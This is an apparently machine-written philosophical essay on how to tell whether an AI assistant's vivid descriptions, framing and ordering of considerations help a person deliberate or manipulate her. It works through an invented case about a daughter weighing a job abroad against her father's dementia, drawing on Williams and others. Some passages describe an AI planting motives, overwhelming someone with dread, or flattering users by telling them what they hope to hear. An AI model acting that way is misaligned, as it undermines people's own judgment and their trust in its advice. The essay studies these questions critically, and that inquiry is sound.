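# Telling sound deliberation from manipulation when an AI supplies vividness and framing

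## What sound deliberation is and what an AI can add to it

Deliberation is the thinking a person does to decide how to act, including checking the facts, comparing aims and picturing how things would turn out. People have always had help with it from relatives, friends, priests and salesmen, and many now also ask AI chatbots. Good help lets someone see reasons they already had. Manipulation, roughly, is influence that wrongs or misuses a person's powers of judgment, though theories disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a good friend and a con artist may both describe something movingly or find a phrase that changes how a choice looks.

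One way to separate sound deliberation from manipulation is to start from the person's own outlook. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) held that a person's reasons for acting must connect with something they care about, or could come to care about by thinking well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) limits that "could" by excluding brainwashing and other violence to a person's capacity to deliberate. An influence has a claim to count as help if it leads someone to a new motive through good thinking from their existing outlook, and it is suspect if no such thinking could have reached that motive.

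### An invented case

Suppose an employer abroad has offered Mara a two-year post, and her father has early dementia. She describes the situation to an AI assistant and asks it to help her decide. Its reply could take any of three forms.

In one version, the assistant describes a visit home in the second year. Her father opens the door and takes her for someone from the clinic. He politely offers her tea and asks whether she has come far. After a while she stops correcting him.

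In another version, the assistant reframes the choice without describing a scene. Mara has written that she would be "leaving him", and the assistant suggests that she think of the job as "two years out of forty", since a working life lasts about forty years.

Or the assistant might go through, in flat wording, only the things Mara mentioned herself: her father, the work, the money and her friends. But it raises her father first, so she reads the rest with him in mind.

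The scene at the door uses vividness, which is concrete, sensory or emotional detail that makes an outcome feel present. "Two years out of forty" is framing, because it describes an option one way when another description, "leaving him", is also accurate. Putting her father at the top of the list directs attention, meaning which considerations a person has in mind when deciding, in what order and how prominently.

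The important question about each of these replies is whether it amplifies a motive Mara already has, by strengthening or awakening it, or creates one that she could not have reached by sound deliberation from her earlier outlook. A rule against false statements would allow all the replies, because none of them has to contain a lie, although the visit is a guess about a future that nobody can check. Looking at which decision a reply favours doesn't help either. The visit makes staying more attractive and the arithmetic makes going more attractive, and either might be the right decision for her. To tell amplifying a motive from creating one, we need to know what sound deliberation is.

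### Williams's account of reasons

Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) starts from an ambiguity in the sentence "she has a reason to do it". The sentence is true on the internal reading only if she has some motive that the action would serve. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams argued that only the internal reading is defensible.

He called everything in a person that can move them to act their "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes desires, "dispositions of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties" and long-term projects. Nothing in it has to be selfish. Mara's set might include ambition, love for her father, a promise to her late mother and a habit of feeling guilty when she misses a Sunday call. These count even if she doesn't think of them as motives. Queloz (2024) points out in *Internalism from the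 ethnographic stance* that a motive can be expressed in someone's deliberation without appearing there as a premise. Mara may just think "he'll be frightened on his own", which expresses her love for her father without mentioning it.

Not everything a person wants gives them a reason to act. The best-known example in *Internal and External Reasons* is a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams says the man only thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. If he drinks it, his desire and his belief will explain why, and he will have acted rationally relative to that belief. But a motive that depends on a false belief gives him no reason. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If Mara's prospective employer would let her work from home for part of each year and nobody has told her, she may already have a reason to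 ask about it. Williams added that the unknown fact has to bear fairly directly on what the person is doing. Otherwise, we can say only that the person would have a reason if they knew.

Correcting the drinker's mistake counts as thinking from his own outlook, even though it overturns what he was about to do. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, finds the explanation in Williams's later writing, where anyone who deliberates at all already has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right. The man never wanted petrol, so telling him what is in the bottle serves the desire he already had. Finlay describes sound deliberation, in Williams's sense, as "fully imaginative and valid thought proceeding from a belief-set purged of errors". Williams's follow-up paper (1995), *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, gives the condition its standard form. A person has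 a reason to do something only if they could reach the conclusion to do it "by a sound deliberative route" from the motivations they already have.

Philosophers have attacked Williams's argument against external reasons for decades, and Finlay catalogues their objections. Many critics think Williams assumed what he needed to prove, that reason cannot require anyone to have a motive they lack. We can use the idea of a sound deliberative route without settling whether external reasons exist, as Bagley (2017) does in *Properly Proleptic Blame*. Even if Mara has a duty to her father that holds whatever she feels, it is a separate question whether the assistant drew on a motive she already had or planted a new one.

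### How deliberation adds and removes motives

In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams describes practical thinking as more than finding the means to satisfy a desire. People look for the most convenient or pleasant way to get what they want, and their other wants control that search. They combine aims, for instance by pursuing them one after another. When two aims conflict, they ask which matters more to them, and Williams insists that this need not involve a common unit for measuring both. They also work out what would count as achieving an aim, as in his example of someone who wants entertainment and decides what would make for an entertaining evening.

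An AI assistant can help with all of this in ordinary ways. It can ask whether the employer would hold the post for a year and work out how often Mara could afford to fly home. It can also ask her whether looking after her father means being in the next street or making sure that he has good care and hears from her every evening. She may find a reason to do something she had not thought of, or learn that one of her reasons was based on a mistake.

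Imagination can change the set more deeply. Williams wrote that a person may want an outcome only because they have not imagined well enough what it would be like. On their own, "or encouraged by the persuasions of others", they may get "some more concrete sense of what would be involved" and lose the desire. Imagination can also create desires. He concluded that we should not think of the set as fixed, and he regarded these possibilities as important for politics as well as private life.

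This passage matters for judging an AI's influence because it shows that neither a new motive nor an appeal to feeling is enough to condemn that influence. As Finlay notes, Williams accepted that imagination can generate desires that do not derive from earlier ones, so a motive that first appears during a conversation can still be the person's own. As for feeling, Mara may have known the word "dementia" for a year without grasping that her father might one day ask her whether she had come far. If his disease is likely to progress that way, a description that makes her feel it has improved her thinking.

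It also makes no difference in itself whether a person or a machine supplies the prompt. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with a standard example from introductory philosophy. Someone believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Another person asks them whether you know it is noon if you look at your watch at noon and it shows the right time, but unknown to you it is broken. Most people conclude that you don't, and are then likely to change their view of what knowledge is. The change of mind is still theirs, even though someone else raised the question. On this account, the same holds when an AI system raises it, as long as considering the question helps the person move towards the equilibrium they are looking for among their own views. The example is an easy case, though, because anyone can inspect it and answer yes or no. A picture of one's father at the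 door does not pose a question in the same way, and it can keep influencing the person after the conversation has ended.

### Owen Wingrave and moving rhetoric

Williams's other famous example concerns persuasion that fails to show what the persuaders want it to. Owen Wingrave is the hero of a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten turned into an opera. His male ancestors were all soldiers, and his family insist that he join the army too, but he hates everything about military life. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams imagines the family saying that there is a reason for Owen to enlist. They would not take this back even if someone proved to them that nothing in his motivational set could lead him to enlist, because they mean it as an external reason, one that doesn't depend on his motivations.

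If Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would acquire a new motivation. Williams grants that this could happen in various ways, and that the family's "moving rhetoric" might give Owen both the belief and the motive. But he says rhetoric is the wrong kind of means to interest the external reasons theorist, who thinks family honour can be a reason for someone like Owen to enlist. That theorist needs Owen to become motivated because he believes he has this reason, and to believe it because he is considering the matter rightly. If a speech merely moves him, his change of mind doesn't show whether he had a reason to enlist.

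Williams was attacking a theory of reasons here, not condemning eloquence or defining manipulation, but the passage contrasts usefully with the one about "the persuasions of others". In both, what other people say changes someone's motives. In the passage on persuasion, the listener comes to understand an outcome better, and the desire changes in response. Owen starts with no motive that would lead him to become a soldier, and the rhetoric gives him one without helping him think any better about the army.

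Mara's scene at the door could help her deliberate well or manipulate her. It may show her what the second year is likely to hold, and she may then respond out of love for her father. Or she may have already thought carefully about his illness and known all of this, and the scene may add only a dread that overwhelms everything else she cares about. Because the text would be identical in both cases, one cannot judge the reply without knowing something about the reader.

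An assistant that told Mara "deep down, you know you want to stay" would be making a claim about her that could be false, and her later agreement would not by itself prove that she had wanted to stay all along. Williams gives the example of a man who persistently denies caring about his health. When we tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine, we may be thinking that "really at some level he must want to be well". Sometimes that is true. If it is not, and the speaker still talks as though the man were irrational, Williams calls the suggestion bluff.

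### Why there is no sharp line

Williams himself raised the objection that if imagining things can add to what a person wants, sound deliberation might be able to reach any conclusion. He accepted that its limits cannot be stated precisely. In *Internal and External Reasons* he wrote that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and he thought a good theory of practical reasoning ought to preserve that unclarity. (John McDowell later built an objection on the possibility of conversion.) *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* traces this imprecision to two sources in Williams: deliberation follows imagination rather than rules, and the motivational set can itself be indeterminate. Mara has no rule for how many futures to picture before she stops, and she may never have settled what being a good daughter requires of her.

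The worry is that the account then permits everything. Bagley reports a case from the philosopher Michael Smith in which a person who pictures any arbitrary state of affairs, such as a lawn with exactly 1,346,117 blades of grass, immediately wants it to exist. Imagination has produced the desire, starting from the person as they are, yet it would be absurd to say that they had a reason to go out and count grass. Williams took this worry seriously. He wrote in a later essay that if any extension of the set is allowed, "we have lost hold" of the idea that these are the agent's own reasons.

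Although the boundary is blurred, some cases are clear. Learning that the bottle contains petrol is sound deliberation on anyone's account. Bagley's examples of the opposite are hitting people on the head or giving them a pill, which might change their minds without engaging them. To explain the cases in between, he borrows from philosophers of language who study vague words. On any sensible way of making "bald" precise, Jean-Luc Picard is bald and James T. Kirk is not, but whether Joe Biden is bald depends on where one draws the line. Bagley thinks that values are vague in the same way. A consideration is definitely a reason of a certain weight for someone if it carries that weight on every admissible way of spelling out what they value. Some ways are inadmissible because nothing in the original values supports them, which is why the desire about the lawn fails. Mara's loyalty to her father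 could mean being with him in person or making sure that he is safe and well cared for, but it could hardly mean that she must never spend a weekend away.

Sound deliberation could often lead a person to more than one conclusion. Bagley's main example is Henry Wilcox in E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*, who refuses his wife a small but important request. Bagley suggests that Henry might have given way if the evening light had fallen differently on her face, and that this response would have been just as true to his existing values. Similarly, if Mara's values leave both going and staying open, the order of a list might determine which she chooses. The assistant would then have settled the matter without creating any motive. So it matters how the reply moved her to the motive, as well as whether she could have arrived at it by herself.

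Williams himself later proposed explaining a person's reasons partly through the ethics of persuasion, in an essay that Bagley quotes. A conclusion may express someone's own reasons if a well-informed adviser could lead them to it openly and sympathetically, telling the truth and relying on the best available understanding of their wants and interests. Such advice, he wrote, "is therefore not manipulative". Queloz quotes him comparing the internalist's attitude with that of "an imaginative and informed advisor" who takes the words "If I were you" seriously. Such an adviser has to know a lot about the person.

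The proposal is attractive, but Bagley notes that Williams never worked it out in detail. It also cannot be a complete test of manipulation. If we decide which reasons are Mara's by asking what an honest adviser could bring her to accept, we already need some idea of what honest advising is.

### What an AI adviser adds in practice

Researchers can now measure the kind of help that chatbots give. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some decided alone. Others first discussed the decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and the experimenters truthfully told them which. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

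The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 from a human adviser, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. Participants rated it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure. 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person was doing, compared with 47% of the human ones. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences were not statistically significant.

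That gives some reason to doubt that a fluent chatbot can talk anyone into anything. But the conversations lasted about four minutes, the system had no instructions to persuade, and the question was much less personal than Mara's, so the results don't show how a scene about her father would affect her.

Participants also judged an adviser less manipulative the more it seemed to agree with them, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisers. Mara's feeling that the assistant was on her side is therefore weak evidence that it treated her fairly. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it named a figure in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. They conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. An adviser who does that may be starting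 from the other person's aims, as Williams wanted, or may just be telling them what they hope to hear.

Anyone judging a reply like the ones Mara received should start with what she cared about before the assistant wrote anything. They should then consider whether the reply's vivid detail informs or distorts, whether its frame reveals or hides something, and what the reply brings to her attention or leaves out. The next questions are whether the influence respected her reasoning and whether she endorses it now that she can see how it worked. The last is whether she can still question the motive, correct it or give it up.

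## Finding out what the person already cares about

Anyone who judges the assistant's reply has to find out what Mara cared about before she read it. The judge might be Mara herself a week later, a friend, or a reviewer at the company that runs the assistant. The best evidence dates from before the reply, since reading it may have changed her memory of what she wanted. Her message is the obvious place to start, because it contains her avowed aims, the ones she would list if asked.

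Such a list is rarely complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* repeats an example of Michael Smith's in which a vain man goes to a certain shop because it has a mirror, though it never occurs to him that this is why. Suppose that before her father became ill, Mara turned down two posts abroad, giving a sensible excuse each time. Together the refusals suggest that she dislikes living far from home, which she has never said and may not have noticed.

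A person's feelings and attention are also evidence of what they care about. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, updates the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that desire lies behind everything people do. On this theory, a desire not only causes action but also makes good news about its object pleasant and bad news unpleasant. It directs attention too, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the pie and not the grain of the table. Sinhababu also separates positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, from aversions, which bring relief or anxiety. A friend could therefore ask Mara how she would have felt if the employer had withdrawn the offer last week. Disappointment would suggest that she really wants to go, while relief would suggest an aversion that her message left out.

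She might well have felt both, in which case both motives belong in the record. Williams notes in *Internal and external reasons* that someone can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to. If Mara loved her father all along, she has a reason to stay, but it may not outweigh her reasons to go. So it also helps to record how she weighed her aims against each other, for instance that she was leaning towards the job and had started looking at flats.

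The judge shouldn't fill gaps in the record with what Mara needs. She may need rest, or a better pension, and have no interest in either. Williams held that if someone's lack of interest in what they need doesn't rest on a false belief and would survive deliberation, they have no internal reason to pursue it. He added that these are strong assumptions, and that we can seldom think we know they are true.

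Unconscious motives are harder, because Williams thought they could explain an action without giving a reason for it. On his view, an unconscious motive gives someone a reason to act only if the action could answer a practical question formed partly by that motive. Suppose Mara was abroad when her mother died and, without knowing it, still wants to have been there. Staying with her father can't bring that about, although it may stand in for it. In such cases, Williams wrote, the action may relate to the hidden motive "only symbolically". If the scene at the door works by stirring up that wish, the wish may explain why Mara turns the job down, but it gives her no reason to. A conscious resolve not to be away a second time would give her a reason, because staying would fulfil it.

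### Amplifying a motive and creating one

In Sinhababu's theory, vivid detail strengthens a desire that a person already has. When people see or imagine vivid images they associate with something they desire, the desire causes much stronger feelings and has substantially more pull on action. Hume illustrated this with a story from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greek states' ships in a nearby port. The Athenians let only Aristides hear it, and he reported that it was greatly to their advantage but terribly unjust. They unanimously voted against it. A historian took this as proof of how much they loved justice, but Hume disagreed because "advantage" is too general a word to picture. As Sinhababu retells the story, the Athenians might have decided otherwise if someone had vividly described naval supremacy to them, with its burning ships and coastal raids.

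A speech like that would have amplified a desire the Athenians already had. A motive can also be new to a person without the influence having created it, if the person could have reached it through sound deliberation. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives an invented example. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware that there is poverty somewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from lung disease, earn low wages, and have employers who break the law to stop them forming a union. The film shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott.

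Darwall thinks that vivid awareness of the workers' suffering could move Roberta without any earlier desire. Sinhababu replies that she already wanted people not to suffer, but nothing in her sheltered life had activated the desire. He compares it to his own strong wish that his mother not come to harm, which he seldom thinks about because he believes she is safe. Roberta's new aim of handing out leaflets serves her older desire that people not suffer. Sinhababu then imagines Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and is a little sadistic. Pinkerton sees the same film, pictures the workers' lives just as vividly, and looks for a summer job helping management intimidate them.

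The evidence that Roberta already had the desire is mainly her shock, and this is the argument's weak point. Sinhababu argues that people who want others not to suffer will feel dismay on learning that others are suffering. Everyone already accepts that desires drive us in hunger, thirst and lust, so he thinks it simpler to explain Roberta's response by a desire as well. That may be right as a general theory of motivation, but it is too generous as a way of judging a single conversation, because anyone who upsets a reader could offer the reader's distress as proof that the motive was already there. If Mara cried over the scene at the door, her crying would count as proof that the assistant hadn't manipulated her.

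An influence that only amplifies existing desires can still lead someone to act against their own priorities. In his book *Humean Nature*, Sinhababu describes planning at noon to spend the evening writing and then wasting it on Facebook. His desire to write is stronger, but by evening Facebook is more vivid to him because it is in front of him and the book is not. He concludes that vividness increases a desire's effects without making the desire stronger. Miyazono (2018), in *Vivid Representations and Their Effects*, doubts that a desire's strength can be separated so neatly from its effects. Many philosophers define a mental state by what it does, and on their view a desire with stronger effects is a stronger desire. Sinhababu (2018), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts that he is using two measures. He counts the boost from vividness when explaining what people do, but not when judging whether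 they act rationally.

Anyone judging Mara's case needs both measures. The scene might appeal only to her love for her father and still persuade her only because she has no equally vivid picture of the job. Her earlier ranking, made when she pictured neither future clearly, is a useful comparison but not a conclusive one, since she may have ranked time with her father too low because she had never pictured losing it. Sinhababu adds that vividness rises with attention and particular detail, so the assistant could balance the two pictures by describing an ordinary working week abroad as concretely as it described the visit home.

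### When every motive counts as latent

Roberta's desire was latent, meaning she had it before anything brought it out. The idea is reasonable but easy to abuse. If the judge may credit Mara with any motive that vivid imagining could produce in her, no influence would count as manipulation. Whatever the assistant made her want, the judge could say that she was always capable of wanting it, and so the motive was already hers.

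Finlay describes a reading of Williams on which a person's motivational set includes everything about their psychology that bears on what could motivate them, even mere dispositions to acquire motives. On a narrower reading, the set contains only desires and similar attitudes. Finlay mentions a related distinction between dispositional desires and dispositions to have desires. Mara still wants her father to be safe when she is asleep, and that is a dispositional desire. If a month of advertising would make her want a sports car that she doesn't want now, she has only a disposition to have that desire. Finlay notes that philosophers who think a desire is itself just a kind of disposition will reject this distinction.

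A judge can still assess what a person already cares about by looking at how widely a motive shows itself. Mara's concern for her father affects what she notices, what worries her and how she spends her Sundays, on occasions that have nothing to do with the assistant. Her susceptibility to advertising might show only when she sees an advertisement.

Very general motives cause the same trouble as latent ones. If the judge writes down that Mara wants to do the right thing, the assistant can lead her to any conclusion it can present as right. Williams rejected a similar move by defenders of external reasons, who might say that every rational person is generally disposed to do whatever there is reason to do, so merely believing in a reason would move them. He answered that this "merely puts off the problem", because we still have to explain what someone believes when they believe there is a reason.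 Similarly, the judge has to say what would make staying right for Mara, given what else she cares about.

### Naming the element and the route in advance

The remedy is to commit to an explanation before the influence occurs. The judge writes down which element of the person's outlook the influence relies on, and the steps by which sound deliberation could lead from that element to the new motive. Then the judge asks whether the same words would be just as persuasive to someone who lacked that element. Scientists who register a hypothesis before collecting data similarly guard against fitting an explanation to whatever they find. If the conversation is already over, the judge can still write down the explanation using only evidence from before the conversation, and only then look at how Mara reacted.

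For the scene at the door, the element might be Mara's wish to spend time with her father while he still knows her. Evidence for it could include the Sunday calls, her phrase "leaving him", and a trip to the coast that she planned last spring because he might not enjoy it in another year. Only a few steps follow from that wish. His illness will probably get worse, and two years may be a large part of the time in which he recognises her. From abroad she would see him only a few times a year, so if she took the job she would lose much of the time she wants with him. She can check these steps with his doctor and an airline. None of them depends on the cup of tea or on his mistaking her for someone from the clinic.

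Suppose Tom has the same job offer, and his father has the same illness. Tom's father left when Tom was small, and Tom doesn't want to see him. If the scene saddens Tom a little but leaves him as keen on the job as before, that supports the idea that it affects Mara because she wants time with her father.

Appealing to something the person already cares about doesn't prove that the influence was sound. Criminals who telephone elderly people and pretend to be a grandchild in trouble rely on real love, and the same call would not move a stranger. But the victims act on that love because of a false belief. Mara's scene could have a similar fault if it implies that her father will have forgotten her by the second year when his doctor expects him to know her for another five. It might also make a real wish so strong that it crowds out everything else she wants.

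Suppose instead that the scene turned Tom against the job as strongly as it turned Mara. Then the wish the judge wrote down is probably not what moved her. This counts against the reply, but it doesn't prove that the assistant created a motive, because Tom may have been responding to something else he and Mara share, such as pity for confused old people. The judge then has to start again from pity and ask what sound deliberation would lead to. Pity could easily lead either of them to volunteer at a care home, but it is much harder to see how it could lead Tom to turn down a job to be near a man he doesn't want to see.

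If the judge can't find anything the person already cared about that could believably have led to the new motive, the suspicion that the assistant created it remains. A sudden desire for a lawn with an exact number of blades of grass is an extreme case, because nobody could have named in advance an existing concern that would lead to it.

Because Tom is imaginary, a judge is making an educated guess about how he would react to the scene. The guess is better when Tom resembles Mara as closely as possible, with the same offer and the same illness in the family. If Tom also hated his present job, we would learn little from his indifference to the scene.

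An assistant could do the first part of this work itself. Before describing anything, it could tell Mara which of her concerns it was about to draw on and ask whether it had understood them, so that she could correct it while she was still calm. But if it has only her message, it knows little beyond her stated aims. It can't know about the two jobs she turned down, or about the wish concerning her mother that she herself hasn't recognised.

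### Smith's puzzle about knowledge and imagination

The procedure assumes that where a person starts affects where deliberation can take them. In *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons*, Michael Smith (2012) argues that Williams's own account puts this in doubt. Williams gives separate roles to knowledge and imagination. People who deliberated correctly would want something only if they would want it knowing all the relevant facts, and only if they would want it while fully and accurately imagining what it would be like. Most philosophers count Williams as an opponent of rationalism, roughly the view that reason by itself can require people to want certain things, but Smith points out that a rationalist could describe deliberation in the same way.

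Williams mentions imagination separately from knowledge, which he would not need to do if imagination only supplied more facts about how things would feel. If it does more, an accurate picture of someone's suffering may be enough to produce a desire to relieve it. Everyone who pictured the suffering accurately would then acquire the desire, and there would be little point in asking what Mara cared about beforehand.

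Smith's earlier theory went some way in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons, *Reasons for Action* (2008), he expected that fully informed people who resolved the conflicts among their desires would all want the same things. Richard Joyce accepts much of the theory but rejects that prediction, because what people end up wanting depends on what they wanted at the start. Smith's theory also made no use of vivid picturing. Lillehammer notes in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* (2000) that it dropped Williams's requirement of imaginative awareness and added a demand that a person's attitudes be unified and coherent. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that his early work was wrong about what makes our most basic desires open to reasoned criticism.

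An internalist can reply to the puzzle that imagination has its own role but still depends on desires the person already has. Pinkerton knows what Roberta knows about the textile workers and imagines it as vividly, yet he ends up on the other side. Sinhababu concludes that imagination, like belief, moves no one to act without a desire for it to work on. Mara knows that her father may stop recognising her. Imagining it makes it feel real and strengthens whatever she already feels about it.

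The reply conflicts with Williams's own claim that imagination can create new desires, because on Sinhababu's theory it can only intensify old ones or prompt reasoning that starts from them. Williams could answer that the new desires grow out of the patterns of emotional reaction that he included in the motivational set. But a judge who accepts any strong reaction as proof of such a pattern will again end up calling everything latent, so there has to be evidence of the pattern from before the conversation. Also, because Pinkerton is an invented character, he can illustrate what the theory predicts but can't show that real people with full knowledge and perfect imagination would go on disagreeing.

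Lillehammer describes a man whose imagination is so poor that he cannot picture how his actions affect others. If he could, he would want to act differently, but no amount of deliberation will help him, only something like therapy. Internalists can respond by asking what a version of him with an adequate imagination would want him to do. Lillehammer thinks this reply gives up internalism, because the standards that make the improved version's thinking sound do not come from the man's own desires. That would be a serious problem for Williams's claim that all reasons are internal. It matters less for the procedure for judging Mara's case, since everyone could be subject to the same standards of good thinking and still start from different concerns. The example also suggests that a vivid description might be most useful if Mara finds it hard to picture the future, because the assistant may then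 be supplying something that she would have supplied herself if she could.

### McDowell on conversion

Suppose Mara had been as indifferent to her father as Tom is to his, and the scene at the door had made her feel, for the first time, that she owed him her company. Nobody could have named in advance an existing concern of hers that led to this feeling, so the judge would conclude that the assistant had created the motive. The philosopher John McDowell would ask why that should count against it.

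McDowell (2012), in *Might there be external reasons?* (first published in 1995), accepts that a person may be unable to reach an external reason by reasoning from their existing motives, but denies that this rules out external reasons. Children learn to care about many things through their upbringing, which usually works partly by non-rational means, and an adult who missed that upbringing might come to care through a conversion. *Normativity in Internal Reason and External Reason Debate*, by Moezzi, quotes McDowell's description of conversion as "an intelligible shift in motivational orientation" that practical reasoning from existing motives does not bring about. McDowell suggests that if the convert now sees things rightly, we can say they have become aware of reasons they had all along.

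McDowell wants reasons to give us a standpoint from which to criticise a person's motives. Sinclair (2017), in *Reasons Internalism and the Function of Normative Reasons*, illustrates this concern with a case from Russ Shafer-Landau. A torturer who enjoys his work and believes in the regime pauses to think, sees that going ahead will frustrate none of his desires, and applies the electrodes. Most people would say he had a reason to stop, even if he could not have found it by deliberating from what he cares about. Sinclair adds that the case omits much of the torturer's psychology, so one can dispute whether he was really unable to find that reason by deliberating.

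Sinclair also reports a gentler example from Elijah Millgram. A man brought up on light verse reads part of a difficult poem by Yeats, realizes he had no idea a poem could be like that, and wants to read more of the same kind. Millgram argues that the man could not have known what the poem would be like for him until he read it, because what an experience is like depends largely on how one evaluates it. An internalist can say that the man already loved poems and that Yeats extended this taste. It is harder to say this about someone who had no interest in poetry.

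In his direct reply to McDowell, in passages that Moezzi quotes, Williams repeats that correct deliberation has no exact limits and leaves room for imagination. Some apparent conversions may therefore be deliberation, if the person's imagination built on something they already cared about. For the other conversions, he insisted that a statement about someone's reasons should "say something special" about that person. The claim that anyone who saw things rightly would stay with a sick father is a general judgement about fathers and children, which may be true but gives us no information about Mara in particular.

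Given this disagreement, the judge can't conclude that a motive is mistaken just because nobody can trace it to Mara's earlier outlook. If McDowell is right, the motive may even be a response to a reason she had failed to see. But Owen Wingrave's family could have called it a conversion too if their speeches had got him into uniform. For McDowell, a change is a conversion only if the person ends up considering the matter rightly, and the change itself is no evidence of that. Someone who defends the assistant by calling Mara's change a conversion has to show, without relying on her new feelings, that she really does owe her father her company.

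## Checking whether vivid detail informs or distorts

Suppose the judge has found that the scene at the door drew on Mara's existing wish for time with her father while he still knows her. The scene could still have misled her about how that time was likely to go. Vivid detail can both inform and distort, even within a single paragraph. It informs when it helps a person understand what an outcome would be like or how likely it is, and distorts when it leads them to give the outcome more weight than an accurate understanding would support.

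### What imagining adds to knowing a fact

The case for vividness is that people can know the facts about something and still not grasp what experiencing it would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. He also describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one taste. The woman is missing a fact, whereas the other person could read everything written about pineapple and still not know how it tastes.

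Sobel defends the view that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they were better informed. The philosopher David Enoch had asked why informed desires should count for more than actual ones. He noted that a new battery improves a watch only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel answers that informed desires have more authority because information and experience give people a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. On that reasoning, a moving description helps Mara only to the extent that it makes her understanding more accurate.

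Vogt (2026), in *Deliberative Imagination*, distinguishes three uses of imagination in decisions. One is diagnostic imagination, which people use to get clear about the situation they are in. For example, after a day of rain, someone imagines that there are frogs on her dark patio and treads carefully. People also imagine how their actions looked to others, to work out whether they owe an apology. Mara might use diagnostic imagination to picture what her father's afternoons are like now, between her calls.

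In imaginative anticipation, people rehearse what they think lies ahead. Someone who has to break bad news runs through the conversation beforehand, often several times and with variations. If the news is a fatal accident and the listener has a heart condition, it makes sense to rehearse what to do if the listener needs medical help. An emergency is less likely than not, but it takes more preparation than a conversation without one.

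People use imagination tests to choose between options. For example, a person with job offers in two cities pictures life in each and asks whether they would like it, which includes whether it fits their values.

Mara is still deciding whether to go, so she will probably read the scene at the door as an imagination test, which needs a fair sample of what going would be like. If she had already decided to go, the scene would make a good rehearsal. It might prepare her for being taken for a stranger, and it wouldn't matter much that the worst visit was unlikely. An assistant that writes a rehearsal for someone who needs a test will tend to give an unlikely outcome too much weight, even if everything it describes could happen.

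Vogt also explains how much we can learn from a feeling. When someone with a toothache shudders at the thought of the dentist, the shudder is probably a reliable sign that the visit will be unpleasant, but they would be wrong to conclude that it is better not to go. In other cases a feeling can settle the matter, as when someone recoils from the thought of being married to a particular person. Mara's dread is good evidence that an unrecognised visit would hurt her. Whether she should turn down the job depends on much else, including how likely such a visit is.

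### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt made vividness part of a procedure for criticising desires. He called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though it isn't the treatment of that name. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes Brandt's definition of it as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time.

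The procedure begins with something a person wants or dislikes for its own sake. Suppose Mara has disliked the idea of living abroad ever since her mother died while she was away. She would bring the relevant facts to mind, for example that her absence did not cause the death. She would picture them as clearly as she could, repeatedly, at moments when they could make a difference, such as when she is looking at flats and feels the aversion. Brandt calls the aversion irrational if it would fade under this treatment and rational if it would survive.

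Brandt's procedure allowed only facts and logic to influence the person deliberating. According to Sennett, he excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. An assistant would therefore violate the procedure if it told Mara what a good daughter would do, however accurate its facts were, or if it praised her each time she moved towards staying.

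For a choice between several actions, Brandt also required balance. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, quotes his advice to bring every outcome and its likelihood "as vividly (and equally) before the mind as possible". Brandt admitted that people cannot fully do this, because nobody can hold every feature of every option in mind at once. He also cited the psychologist R. N. Shepard's observation that people who have just made a complicated choice sometimes realise it was not the best, even by their own standards.

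Brandt thought the procedure could change what people want because they learn many of their desires by association. Piper gives the example of an adult who craves condensed milk overwhelmingly, having learned as an infant to connect it with being cared for. The craving rests on the mistaken assumption that care and condensed milk go together, and it leaves out friendship and affection. Reminding oneself that condensed milk and care are different might weaken the craving.

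The same reasoning seems to condemn far too much. People also learn to love Christmas carols and their mothers by association, and Brandt saw that nearly every learned desire might count as irrational if we only had to conceive of such reminders weakening it. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeating the facts would actually diminish it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper replies that this is no distinction, because what "would" happen is still a matter of imagined circumstances. That objection to the definition is fair, but it matters less in practice, since Mara can try the exercise for a fortnight and see whether her dislike of living abroad weakens.

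Sennett's objection about stubborn desires is more serious for judging an AI's influence. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no facts will shift them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett points out that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends would then have a rational desire to drink. By the same standard, an assistant could make a motive rational by instilling it so deeply that no one could argue Mara out of it. A motive is therefore suspect if it disappears as soon as she pictures the facts properly, but its survival is weak evidence in its favour.

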